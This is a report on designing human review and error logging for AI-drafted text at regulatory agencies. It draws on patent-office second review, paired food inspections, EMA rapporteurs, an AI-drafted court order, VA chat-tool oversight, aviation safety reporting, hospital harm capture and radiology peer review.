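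According to Patent Planet (2012), Lemley's *Fixing the Patent Office* (2012) criticized the one-sided design, in which two examiners had to agree to allow a patent but one could reject it. Lemley compared the 16% approval rate for business methods with an average of 72%. This design lowers approvals even if the second reviewer is no more accurate than the first, because nobody reviews a rejection and so either examiner's mistaken objection stands. Lemley nevertheless included a second review among the reforms that might work.

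A drug regulator that sends only reassuring AI-generated passages to a second reader has the same problem. If the tool misreports 14 liver injuries as 41, the first reader may recommend against a useful drug, and no one will check the number. The regulator should choose passages by how much its decision depends on them, whether they are reassuring or alarming.

The review changed within five years. Patently-O reported in 2005 that the "second pair of eyes" had become a meeting at which the examiner explained to a senior examiner and a supervisor why the application deserved approval. In this report's terms, an independent look had turned into a primed check under the same name. Patently-O expected approvals to exceed 700 that year and thought the new procedure might be part of the reason. An agency that tracked only whether a second review had taken place would have missed the change.

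That May, the office extended the enhanced review to every field of technology. Its error rate for approved applications was 5.3% in 2004 and 4.6% in 2005, and fell for three more years, according to Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*. These figures are better evidence than the approval rates because they measure errors, but they have no comparison group, and the wider review covered only part of the 2005 financial year.

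By 2012 the office had ended the programme for business methods. The law firm Finnegan (2011) put the approval rate at 23.5% in 2010, after the number of examiners in the field had more than quadrupled in ten years. Neither the earlier fall in the approval rate nor the later rise proves that standards changed.

Applicants could also avoid the stricter treatment through classification. Orozco gives the example of a Facebook patent application for linking terms people use on social media to topics and demographic groups. It arguably described a business method, but it went into the database category and avoided the extra rules. A policy that reserves second readings for "safety findings" risks the same problem, because someone has to decide whether a sentence about liver enzymes is a safety finding or background.

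### Food inspectors in King County

A randomised experiment with food safety inspections avoided several of the patent office's problems. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran it with the public health department for Seattle and King County, Washington, and described it in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). The department randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to more than four months of peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant or other food business together, recorded health code violations separately, and then discussed where they differed.

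Pairs of inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they were looking at the same kitchen on the same day. When they disagreed, at least one inspector must have been wrong or the code unclear. The department used the disagreements to identify the rules that caused trouble, and staff developed guidance and training on those rules in weekly sessions.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Inspectors who had taken part in peer review recorded 17% to 19% more violations. Their results also varied less from one inspector to another. King County later made peer review standard practice.

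The increase in recorded violations could mean that inspectors became stricter or that they became more accurate, and no one re-inspected the kitchens to check. The smaller variation between inspectors is stronger evidence of improvement, because a restaurant's score then depends less on who inspects it, but inspectors can also agree on the wrong reading of a rule.

The paired visits in the experiment helped because they changed how inspectors worked afterwards, on inspections that no one double-checked. A review division that can't give every important passage a second reading could similarly run paired readings for a few months, find out where its reviewers disagree about AI-generated text, and write guidance on those points. However, the inspectors could see the whole kitchen, whereas two reviewers who start from the same draft would have less to disagree about.

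### Two countries for each European medicine

The European Medicines Agency plans for reviewers to disagree. When a company applies for EU-wide approval of a new medicine, the agency's human medicines committee normally appoints two members from different countries, a *rapporteur* and a *co-rapporteur*, to each lead a team of assessors, usually at a national medicines agency. Traditionally, both teams assess the company's file and report by day 80 of a 210-day timetable. The other committee members comment, and the committee sends the company a single list of questions by day 120.

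Teams in two countries have different employers and managers, so their judgments should depend less on each other than those of colleagues in the same office. Both teams read the same company file, so neither can detect something that the company left out. If both national agencies began using the same AI model to summarise that file, the second team's review would lose some of its value even though the procedure had not changed.

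EU law requires the committee to appoint a rapporteur but only permits a co-rapporteur, so a second team isn't guaranteed. The teams may also have less time, since the European Commission proposed in 2023 to cut the standard assessment from 210 to 180 days. The second team could save time by commenting on the first team's report instead of writing its own, but its check would no longer be independent because it would see the first team's conclusions before forming its own.

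The committee has to settle differences between the teams but doesn't have to count them. Its final opinion shows whether the medicine won approval, but an outsider can't learn from it whether the second team caught a wrong number or the two teams weighed the same evidence differently. Someone could count these differences by comparing the two reports with the source file.

### The court order that skipped its review

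On 20 July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case that a teachers' federation had brought against state officials. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The defendants pointed out errors, and three days later the court replaced it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes together the errors in this order and in one from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey. The orders misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case, and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Anyone with the statute and the case file could have caught these false statements.

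In a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that every draft opinion normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results his clerks verify. Someone had posted this document, an early draft, before any of that review took place. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

Wingate responded by requiring a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum before it reaches him. His staff must also print all cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and adopted a written policy of multi-level review.

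The second clerk may well catch errors that the first misses, but the July order is no evidence for that, because no one applied the existing checks to it. Someone could skip the second clerk's review in the same way, by posting the wrong file. A lock that prevents staff from issuing a document until the reviewer has signed it off would have stopped this order, but Wingate mentions none in his letter.

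The printed cases help a little with this, since a draft without its bundle of paper looks unfinished. They also make it easy to spot an invented case or a misquotation from a real one. They don't reveal a relevant precedent that the draft left out. They also would not have exposed the people who had nothing to do with the case, because the reviewer needs the court file to spot them.

In his letter, written three months after the order, Wingate said he did not expect a mistake like this to happen again, but he did not report how many errors the second clerk had caught or missed. A year without another publicly known error would not prove much, because the July errors came to light only when the defendants read the order closely and objected. To learn whether the rule works, the court would have to keep the drafts from before the second clerk's review and record what the clerk changed.

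## Recording erroneous AI suggestions

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its health staff AI chat tools without a formal way to track the tools' errors, and its inspector general has described the consequences.

### What inspectors found at Veterans Affairs

The VA runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. Its staff may enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and copy the answers into medical records. In October 2025 the inspector general's office (VA OIG) began a national review of this practice. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes.

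VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning issued in January before the review was finished, reported that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VHA therefore had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns.

The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared through an internal app and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. The VA tests and monitors a different tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, because it treats that tool as high-impact. It did not treat the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the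 inspectors called this analogy flawed because the tools write new text.

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The form's list of causes did not include AI. The VA's patient safety centre had requested the addition in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. Someone reporting a wrong dose might therefore classify it by what happened to the patient and never mention the AI tool. Medical records did not label AI-generated text, so nobody could find the notes that a faulty prompt had produced.

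There was probably something to report. In a study the inspectors cite, AI-written clinical notes had a 1.5% rate of false or invented content and left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. Medical device databases have a similar gap. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes how reports had to be screened by hand because the device naming system had no codes for AI.

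The inspectors recommended that the VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits and who oversees them, consider applying the safeguards it uses for high-impact tools, and build AI risks into its patient safety programmes, with training in how to report them. The department agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two outright, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three. The patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting form. That will make it possible to count AI-related reports, but tracing an error to other notes also requires labels, and in its reply the department promises only unspecified "transparency mechanisms".

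### Which corrections count as errors

An agency starting an error log first has to decide what to record, because people change AI drafts for many reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 medical notes at a Californian university hospital. Software found 1,804 changes to the wording, about nine per note, which the researchers grouped into 713 edits. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 27% medication, 12% terminology and 7% style.

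Most edits therefore changed clinical content, but not every such edit corrected an AI mistake. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 notes that a commercial tool had drafted from recorded appointments. They sort content edits into five kinds: correcting a fact, adding something missing, cutting something unnecessary, making a statement more specific, and changing how certain it sounds. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the tool's inputs did not support, for example because the doctor knew something that nobody had said aloud. The estimate is rough because it relies on an AI classifier, which flagged 57% of the notes and was right in 80% of a sample of 20 checked by one researcher. Clinicians also edit for legal and workflow reasons, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical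 notes*.

A workable rule is that an AI suggestion is an error if it conflicts with the source, has no support in it, or leaves out something and so makes the passage misleading. Changing "twelve" to "12" or shortening a correct paragraph doesn't count. If the study report calls a liver injury "possibly drug-related" and the draft omits "possibly", that is an error. If the draft reports the company's conclusion correctly and the reviewer adds her own doubts, as her job requires, the suggestion is not an error.

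Missing information needs more care to classify. A reviewer who adds something the company told her by telephone that morning is not correcting the tool, which had no access to it. But if the information was in a document on the agency's own platform and the software failed to retrieve it, the agency should log an error, even though the language model never received the document.

People will still disagree about individual cases. Guo and colleagues' eight coders practised together and refined their definitions, but their agreement was only moderate (0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They were sorting edits by topic, which ought to be easier than judging whether a tool was wrong. Each entry should therefore record both readers' answers and a status, such as confirmed, disputed or rejected.

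It also helps to record why readers disagreed. Lonkar distinguishes between a reader's mistake, unclear evidence, unclear definitions and a source document that contradicts itself. If two toxicologists disagree because the agency never defined "adverse", a better definition will prevent more disputes than a better tool. If the study report gives two different numbers, someone has to ask the company which is correct.

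### A complete entry

Suppose a company gave a drug to dogs for 26 weeks. Kidney damage appeared in none of the eight dogs on 10 mg per kilogram a day, three of the eight on 30 mg and seven of the eight on 100 mg. The highest dose without harm was 10 mg. The tool's draft gave it as 30 mg, a figure from an interim report written at week 13, before the damage appeared. Toxicologists compare the highest dose without harm with the human dose to work out the safety margin, so the error made the margin look three times as large as it was.

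The second reader's log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 117, 14 October 2026 | Software |
| Passage | Toxicology review, long-term studies, sentence 12 | Software |
| Prompt | "Summarise the 26-week dog study and give the highest dose without harm" | Software |
| Documents the tool had | Interim report (week 13) and final report (week 26) | Software |
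| Tool version | Versions of the drafting tool, the model, the document search and the text conversion | Software |
| Suggestion | "The highest dose without adverse effects was 30 mg/kg a day" | Software |
| Correct source | Final report, page 88, table of kidney findings | Second reader |
| Correction | 10 mg/kg a day | Second reader |
| Type | False statement: a real figure from the wrong document | Second reader |
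| Severity | Could change the decision, because it triples the safety margin | Second reader |
| First reader's action | Accepted the error | Second reader |
| Caught by, and stage | Second reader, in the blind reading, before the team leader signed off | Software |
| Status | Confirmed; the first reader agrees | Both readers |
| Related entries | 118: the draft omits the kidney damage at 30 mg | Second reader |
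| Suspected cause | Tool preferred the interim report (probable) | Staff who run the tool |
| Follow-up | Search for other reviews in which the tool had both an interim and a final report | Staff who run the tool |

Once the agency marks AI-generated passages and stores their details, software can fill in about half of this, leaving the second reader to write a few short answers. A button next to the passage could open the form. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, suggests something similar for electronic medical records, with a screenshot and technical details attached to each report.

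The version field has four parts because, as Lonkar points out, a model's version number is not enough when the surrounding software also affects the result. In the earlier liver case, the software that converted the scan could have been at fault, and an agency that recorded only the model's version might have blamed the wrong component.

The list of error types should be short. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, uses four: statements that contradict the source, statements the source doesn't support, claims attributed to the wrong source, and omissions with clinical consequences. The invented dog study entry belongs to the third type. Types based on the technology become outdated quickly. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that a scheme devised before the current kind of language model would now put most incidents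 under "other".

Severity needs its own field because the most frequent type of error may not be the most serious. In the study that the VA inspectors cite, omissions were more common than false statements, but only 17% of omissions were major, compared with 44% of false statements. Three levels are probably enough for a regulator: errors that could change the decision, errors that need correcting but could not change it, and trivial errors.

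Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Staff can count either way if they give each error its own entry and link entries with the same suspected cause. The word "probable" in the sample entry follows another scheme they describe, which marks each technical cause as known or only potential. Staff who investigate later can then see which causes their colleagues had guessed.

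### The four outcomes

Lonkar proposes recording what happened when a person reviewed the machine's output, and distinguishes four outcomes:

- The machine made an error and the reviewer corrected it.
- The machine made an error and the reviewer accepted it.
- The machine was right and the reviewer changed its output unnecessarily.
- The reviewer could not settle the question and passed it on.

An override log of the kind the UK's data protection regulator recommends would mix AI errors that reviewers corrected with correct suggestions that they rejected, and would miss errors that they accepted. Accepted errors matter most for safety, and they can be common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an AI system in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers later found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these recommendations, 67 had reached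 the final medical notes. A log of every error the clinicians corrected would therefore have missed more than half of the harmful recommendations.

The third outcome also occurs in practice. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people edited AI-written video descriptions for blind viewers. Most left some subtle errors in place, such as a circle drawn around the wrong part of a neuron, and some of their edits introduced new problems.

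Nobody can log the second or third outcome when it happens, because the reviewer believes she is right. The agency learns of these outcomes later, through a second reader, an audit or a complaint from the company. The log therefore has to allow staff to add late entries and amend old ones.

Lonkar's scheme describes one reviewer, so an agency with two readers should record an outcome for each reader. In the dog study, the first reader accepted the error and the second corrected it. If both had accepted it, it could have become an escaped error. The disputed liver failure in the patient who had taken paracetamol would fall under the fourth outcome until a third person decided.

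### Three ways to collect entries

An agency can invite staff to report errors, require them to, or have software compare each draft with the final text.

| Method | Effort | Completeness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Low for most staff, a few minutes for each report | Poor | Towards striking errors and staff who are willing to report |
| Compulsory entries | A few seconds for every passage, and minutes for each error | Good for passages someone properly checks | Towards "no error" when readers are in a hurry |
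| Automatic capture of edits | None when editing, but a lot of sorting later | Nearly every edit, but no accepted errors | Towards drafts that people edit heavily, for whatever reason |

When reporting is voluntary, people may just tell a colleague instead, which the Swiss physicians preferred to using formal channels. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes under-reporting by nurses to workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. The people who receive the reports in hospitals are also short of time. They are often unit managers with many other duties, and some compile the statistics by hand, according to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*. A regulator should assign the reports to someone who has time to handle them, or reporters will hear nothing back and stop reporting.

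Compulsory entries add little time to the review. In the earlier example with 400 passages, the two readers together catch about 18 material errors. Recording these at five minutes each takes an hour and a half, and marking every passage as right or wrong at five seconds each takes another half an hour, compared with 100 hours for a second reading of all the passages. The greater danger is that a tired reader marks everything as correct. A high completion rate would then be little evidence of careful checking, as with the Sydney nurses' double-checks.

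Automatic capture takes no effort from reviewers, but it misses errors in text that they leave unchanged or discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. An automated checker counted 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used and 989 in the drafts they had not. Software that compared used drafts with the final messages would therefore have covered only 3.5% of the errors. A few kinds of error, including a failure to direct the patient to more urgent care, were more common in the used drafts, but only by about one percentage point, which is one or two of the 132 messages.

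Automated monitoring has limits even for faults in the software itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Combining these methods can fill gaps that each leaves on its own. Second readers could record an outcome for every passage they check, while everyone else could use a button to report errors voluntarily. Software could then list edits that changed a number but have no log entry, and a person could check a sample of them to see how much the log is missing.

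All three methods can expose someone who accepted an error. If managers use the log in performance reviews, a first reader has good reason to ask her colleague to correct the figure without logging it. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* summarises research from other safety-critical fields showing that recorded incident rates can depend heavily on incentives and on whether people can report confidentially or without punishment.

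The VA may run into this problem. Its inspectors cite guidance that recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events, but the department's planned rules will include penalties for inappropriate use of AI. Someone unsure whether a prompt was allowed may choose not to report the result. A regulator could record the reader's role instead of their name, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. The promise matters more, because a drug application may have only one toxicology reviewer, so everyone in the division would know who the role refers to.

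### Counting suggestions as well as errors

Even a well-kept log cannot show how reliable a tool is unless the agency also knows how many suggestions the tool made. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use the system, how often it fails, and how readily people report the failures. For an error log, the number of entries is roughly

suggestions × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those recorded.

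Suppose a tool makes 2,000 suggestions in a quarter, 3% are wrong, and reviewers notice 70% of the errors and record half of those. The log gains 21 entries. If training raises the share of noticed errors that they record to 90%, the log gains 38 entries, although the tool is no worse. If instead a new version cuts the error rate to 1% and staff use it three times as much, the log again gains 21 entries, so it doesn't show the improvement. When the VA adds its AI category, reports will presumably rise from zero because staff will record more of the errors they notice.

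*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts do not estimate risk until someone defines the exposure, such as miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question about who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. A toxicology division might ask how many of the summaries that Elsa drafted from scanned reports gave a wrong dose each quarter.

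The right denominator depends on the type of error. For wrong figures, the agency can divide the number of errors by the number of figures the tool supplied. An omission has no passage to count, so the number of study reports the tool summarised is a better denominator. The usage log can supply both totals. Lonkar's four outcomes don't include correct suggestions that the reviewer left alone, which are probably the most common case, so the agency has to count those separately.

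Trends are safer to interpret than absolute numbers, as long as people's reporting habits stay the same. An agency should therefore note in the log when it changes the form, trains staff or switches to a new version of the tool.

### Trade secrets and requests for the log

The dog study entry contains unpublished results for a drug that is not yet on the market. To learn from it, a toxicologist in another division needs to know that the tool confused an interim report with a final one, but not which company's drug it was. The log can keep the company's data in restricted fields and put a general description where all reviewers can search it. To report the fault to the tool's developer, staff could reproduce it with an invented study.

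The log will almost certainly be a federal record, which the agency may delete only under an approved schedule. Staff will rely on the log and circulate it, and both count towards making it a record under National Archives and Records Administration guidance. An audit trail in an AI system is not automatically a record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. Copying a faulty output from the usage log into an error entry probably has the same effect. General schedules already cover records of auditing and evaluating AI systems, but not data kept solely for training AI. An agency that turned its log into training material would therefore need its own schedule before deleting that material.

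Outsiders will probably ask to see the error log, since they already request staff members' AI chats. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* reports that a New York Times journalist asked the US Treasury for one staff member's conversations with any generative AI system. The Australian Department of Health received a request for nearly three months of its Secretary's AI chat logs. Companies also seek documents from agencies' internal reviews. Juul Labs sued the FDA for documents behind the agency's refusal to authorise some of the firm's e-cigarettes, and in 2024 a court ruled partly for each side, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*.

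US agencies may withhold confidential commercial information. FOIA Advisor summarises a case about construction bids in which the agency showed that it treated the bids as private and that releasing them would foreseeably harm commercial interests. But the agency failed to show that it had released everything it could separate from the protected parts. Restricted fields would make that separation much easier. Another exemption can protect internal deliberations before a decision, though usually not the plain facts in them.

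An error log gives an agency a record that someone corrected the AI's faulty drafts. Without one, the agency would avoid some embarrassing headlines, but the usage log would still hold those drafts, with no record of their correction.

### The case for a lighter record

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) advises against creating more paperwork than a task needs. It accepts existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, as enough for many uses of AI, and calls for a review log only "if deemed appropriate". For repetitive work such as converting scanned pages to text, checking a sample may be enough. Uses the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed requirements.

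This is sensible advice for internal emails and meeting notes. Every compulsory field takes time away from reading sources, and staff who have to fill in sixteen fields for each misspelt name will soon stop looking for them. Even the VA inspectors kept their account of AI use short. They used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and reported that they checked the output against the source material, but did not say how many errors they found.

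A sign-off identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't help the next toxicologist avoid the same fault. Oregon's optional log wouldn't help her much either, because it tracks who reviewed what, and the advice doesn't cover errors. Sampling scanned pages is also risky when an approval depends on them, since one lost digit in a table hid ten liver injuries.

A regulator can reduce the work of recording errors by requiring less detail for less serious ones. For a trivial error, the reader need only click to add it to a tally. For an error that needs correcting but could not affect the decision, the reader could enter the correction and the type of error, and the software could store the rest. The reader would complete a full entry only for errors that could change a decision and for the first few examples of any recurring fault.

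## What error reporting achieved in aviation, hospitals and radiology

US pilots have reported their own mistakes to a national system since 1976, and American radiologists have scored each other's readings since 2002. Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, must track medical errors and harm. These records have led to some useful improvements. But many errors went unrecorded, and an agency that logs its AI tool's mistakes could miss some for the same reasons.

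### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). In December, TWA flight 514 hit the mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, started a reporting programme the following year. It then asked NASA to run the programme because it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it, and NASA receives and analyses reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

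People who report get limited immunity, on terms set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
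- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

The rules on confidentiality are stricter than those on immunity. NASA returns the strip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, deletes the identifying data, and eventually destroys the original report. After the first 1.4 million reports, NASA wrote that it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

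### How a report becomes an alert

By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are current or former pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell a hazard from a complaint. They combine reports of the same event, decide which ones need a full analysis, and may telephone the reporter with questions.

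If a report describes a hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever could fix it. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It agreed to repaint and enlarge the "X" on a piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would think the pavement was in use. In response to another alert that year, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and promised a correction by October.

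NASA picked these examples as successes, and its briefing does not give the share of alerts that led to a change or estimate how many accidents were prevented. Still, the examples suggest that such a system works well for faults that can mislead many people. The charts and markings would have kept misleading other pilots, just as faulty conversion of scanned tables could mislead reviewers in several divisions at once.

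The number of reports varies with the amount of air traffic, so it can't serve as an error rate. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. As with an error log, the count also depends on how readily people report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset when they are not. A sudden cluster of similar reports is still a good reason to investigate.

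### How much harm hospitals record

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospital reporting systems miss, by first finding cases of harm and then asking the hospitals whether they had a record of them.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 instances of harm from medical care. OIG inspectors asked the hospitals about each instance. All 189 hospitals that answered had an incident reporting system, but the systems had captured only 14% of the instances. Of the 18 instances that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported two.

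HHS OIG inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The later figures in the table come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
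|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capturing an event | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 captured events | 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information |
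| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The later study also counted events that hospitals had found without staff reports, so the increase from 14% to 35% does not mean that staff now report more. Hospitals had found most of the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Similarly, an agency that searches its finished documents for errors, instead of only waiting for reports, will probably find many that nobody entered in its error log.

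In the earlier study, the main explanation hospital administrators gave was that staff had not seen the events as reportable, rather than that they feared blame. The administrators thought this was true of 62% of all the events, most often because nobody had visibly made an error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. The administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had each expected someone else to report them. These are the administrators' guesses, and nurses who kept quiet for fear of their manager may not have told that manager why.

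The inspector general counts all harm from care "regardless of preventability, severity or cause", as BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes the later report. Hospitals could also object that this standard is too strict. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* puts the preventable share of harm at 43% for the 2018 patients, and a nurse who doesn't file an error report about an unavoidable side effect has not obviously done anything wrong. But this objection doesn't explain why hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

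Whether staff reported an event depended heavily on what they had learned to report. In the earlier sample, they reported every patient fall, which hospitals often target in their safety work, but only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common cause of harm. The inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. The inspector general recommended such a list in 2012, and the two federal agencies responsible agreed. Thirteen years later, the inspectors again found that hospitals missed events because they defined harm too narrowly.

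A reviewer could get used to an AI tool's habits in the same way. If every toxicology summary omits the dose formulation analysis, she may add it each time without thinking of it as an error. An agency should therefore give its staff a short list of example errors, including several omissions, and tell them to log familiar errors too.

### RADPEER's scores

Radiologists reading a new scan often look at the patient's earlier scans and the reports on them. The American College of Radiology (ACR) built a checking programme, RADPEER, on this habit. The later reader scores the earlier report from 1, for agreement, to 4, for missing something that a radiologist should almost always find. The ACR compiles the scores for each radiologist and each practice. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) reports that more than 10,000 radiologists,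 about a third of those in the United States, had taken part by then.

RADPEER recorded some disagreement, a score of 2 or more, in 3.7% of cases in 2004 and 2.9% in 2009. Serious disagreements, scored 3 or 4, occurred in 0.8% and 0.4% of cases. O'Keeffe and colleagues used the same scale at a large practice in Edmonton, Canada, and found disagreement in only 0.7% of cases and serious disagreement in 0.6%. At that rate, a radiologist has to review about 170 cases to find one serious disagreement.

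Critics have long thought these rates too low. In studies where radiologists read the same images without seeing each other's reports, they disagreed in up to 30% of cases. Such studies use more abnormal images and record more findings, which explains part of the gap. But O'Keeffe and colleagues also cite the view that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues, and a study in which reviewers gave a score of 1 while criticising the report in their comments. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) found significant errors in 3% to 4% of externally reviewed imaging studies, up to ten times the RADPEER rate. That figure comes from an organisation that carries out external reviews and so had an interest in the result. RADPEER is also a primed check, in which the later reader sees the earlier report, and this could lower the rate even if everyone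 scored honestly.

The scores caused trouble among colleagues too. *CAR Peer Learning Guide* (Torres, Costa and colleagues, 2022), written for Canadian radiologists, describes a study in which radiologists were more likely to report a discrepancy shortly after receiving one themselves. In a survey the guide cites, only 13% took part for reasons other than a hospital or accreditation requirement. Researchers quoted in Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* said some radiologists found the scoring "awkward, anxiety-provoking, damaging to personal relationships". Anonymity might not be enough to fix this. In a survey reported by Radiology Business, 38% of respondents thought it would improve the reporting of disagreements and 30% thought it would not.

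Scoring also did little for its original purpose. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, the process very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist.

### Peer learning without scores

Many practices have since replaced scoring with *peer learning*. A radiologist who finds an instructive case sends it to a colleague who leads the programme, as RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* describes. The leader gives feedback to the person who read the scan and may present the case to the whole group without names.

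*Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports five significant discrepancies at a Philadelphia hospital network in 2018, the last year of scoring, and 416 submissions in 2019, the first year of peer learning.

The real increase in reported errors was smaller than it appears from these figures. Of the 416 submissions, 146 were "great calls", in which a colleague had spotted something subtle. The other 270 included minor errors, whereas the five from 2018 were only those rated clinically significant. Radiologists had also stopped reviewing cases at random, and now submitted any discrepancy they noticed and had to make at least two reviews a month. The way cases are chosen can greatly affect how many discrepancies are found. Torres and colleagues cite a study in which none of 1,690 randomly selected cases contained a significant discrepancy, but 130 of 190 cases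 chosen in other ways did.

Radiologists reported more errors after the network dropped the scores, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from feeling safer. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the radiologists later made fewer mistakes. In their survey, 17 of 22 respondents thought the new system offered more opportunities to learn.

Peer learning can't provide error rates, because people choose which cases to submit. An agency would have to measure error rates separately, for instance with seeded errors. Some practices evidently want both, because the ACR announced a replacement, due in summer 2026, that combines routine review with peer learning, according to ACR's *RADPEER*.

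### Who gets blamed for the tool's mistake

Even when the AI tool made the mistake, an error log can expose the first reader who accepted it. This makes the log more like RADPEER than like the pilots' system. A pilot mostly reports his own mistake and gets protection in return, whereas the second reader reports something that could embarrass a colleague. Immunity for the person who reports would therefore leave the first reader unprotected.

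The agency's promise not to punish honest mistakes should therefore cover the first reader, including in performance reviews. The FAA's conditions are a useful model for the exceptions. The promise should not cover someone who recorded a check she never made, because that is deliberate. But the agency should not adopt the FAA's five-year condition, because even a careful reader who uses the tool every day will miss errors more than once, and she should not lose her protection after the first.

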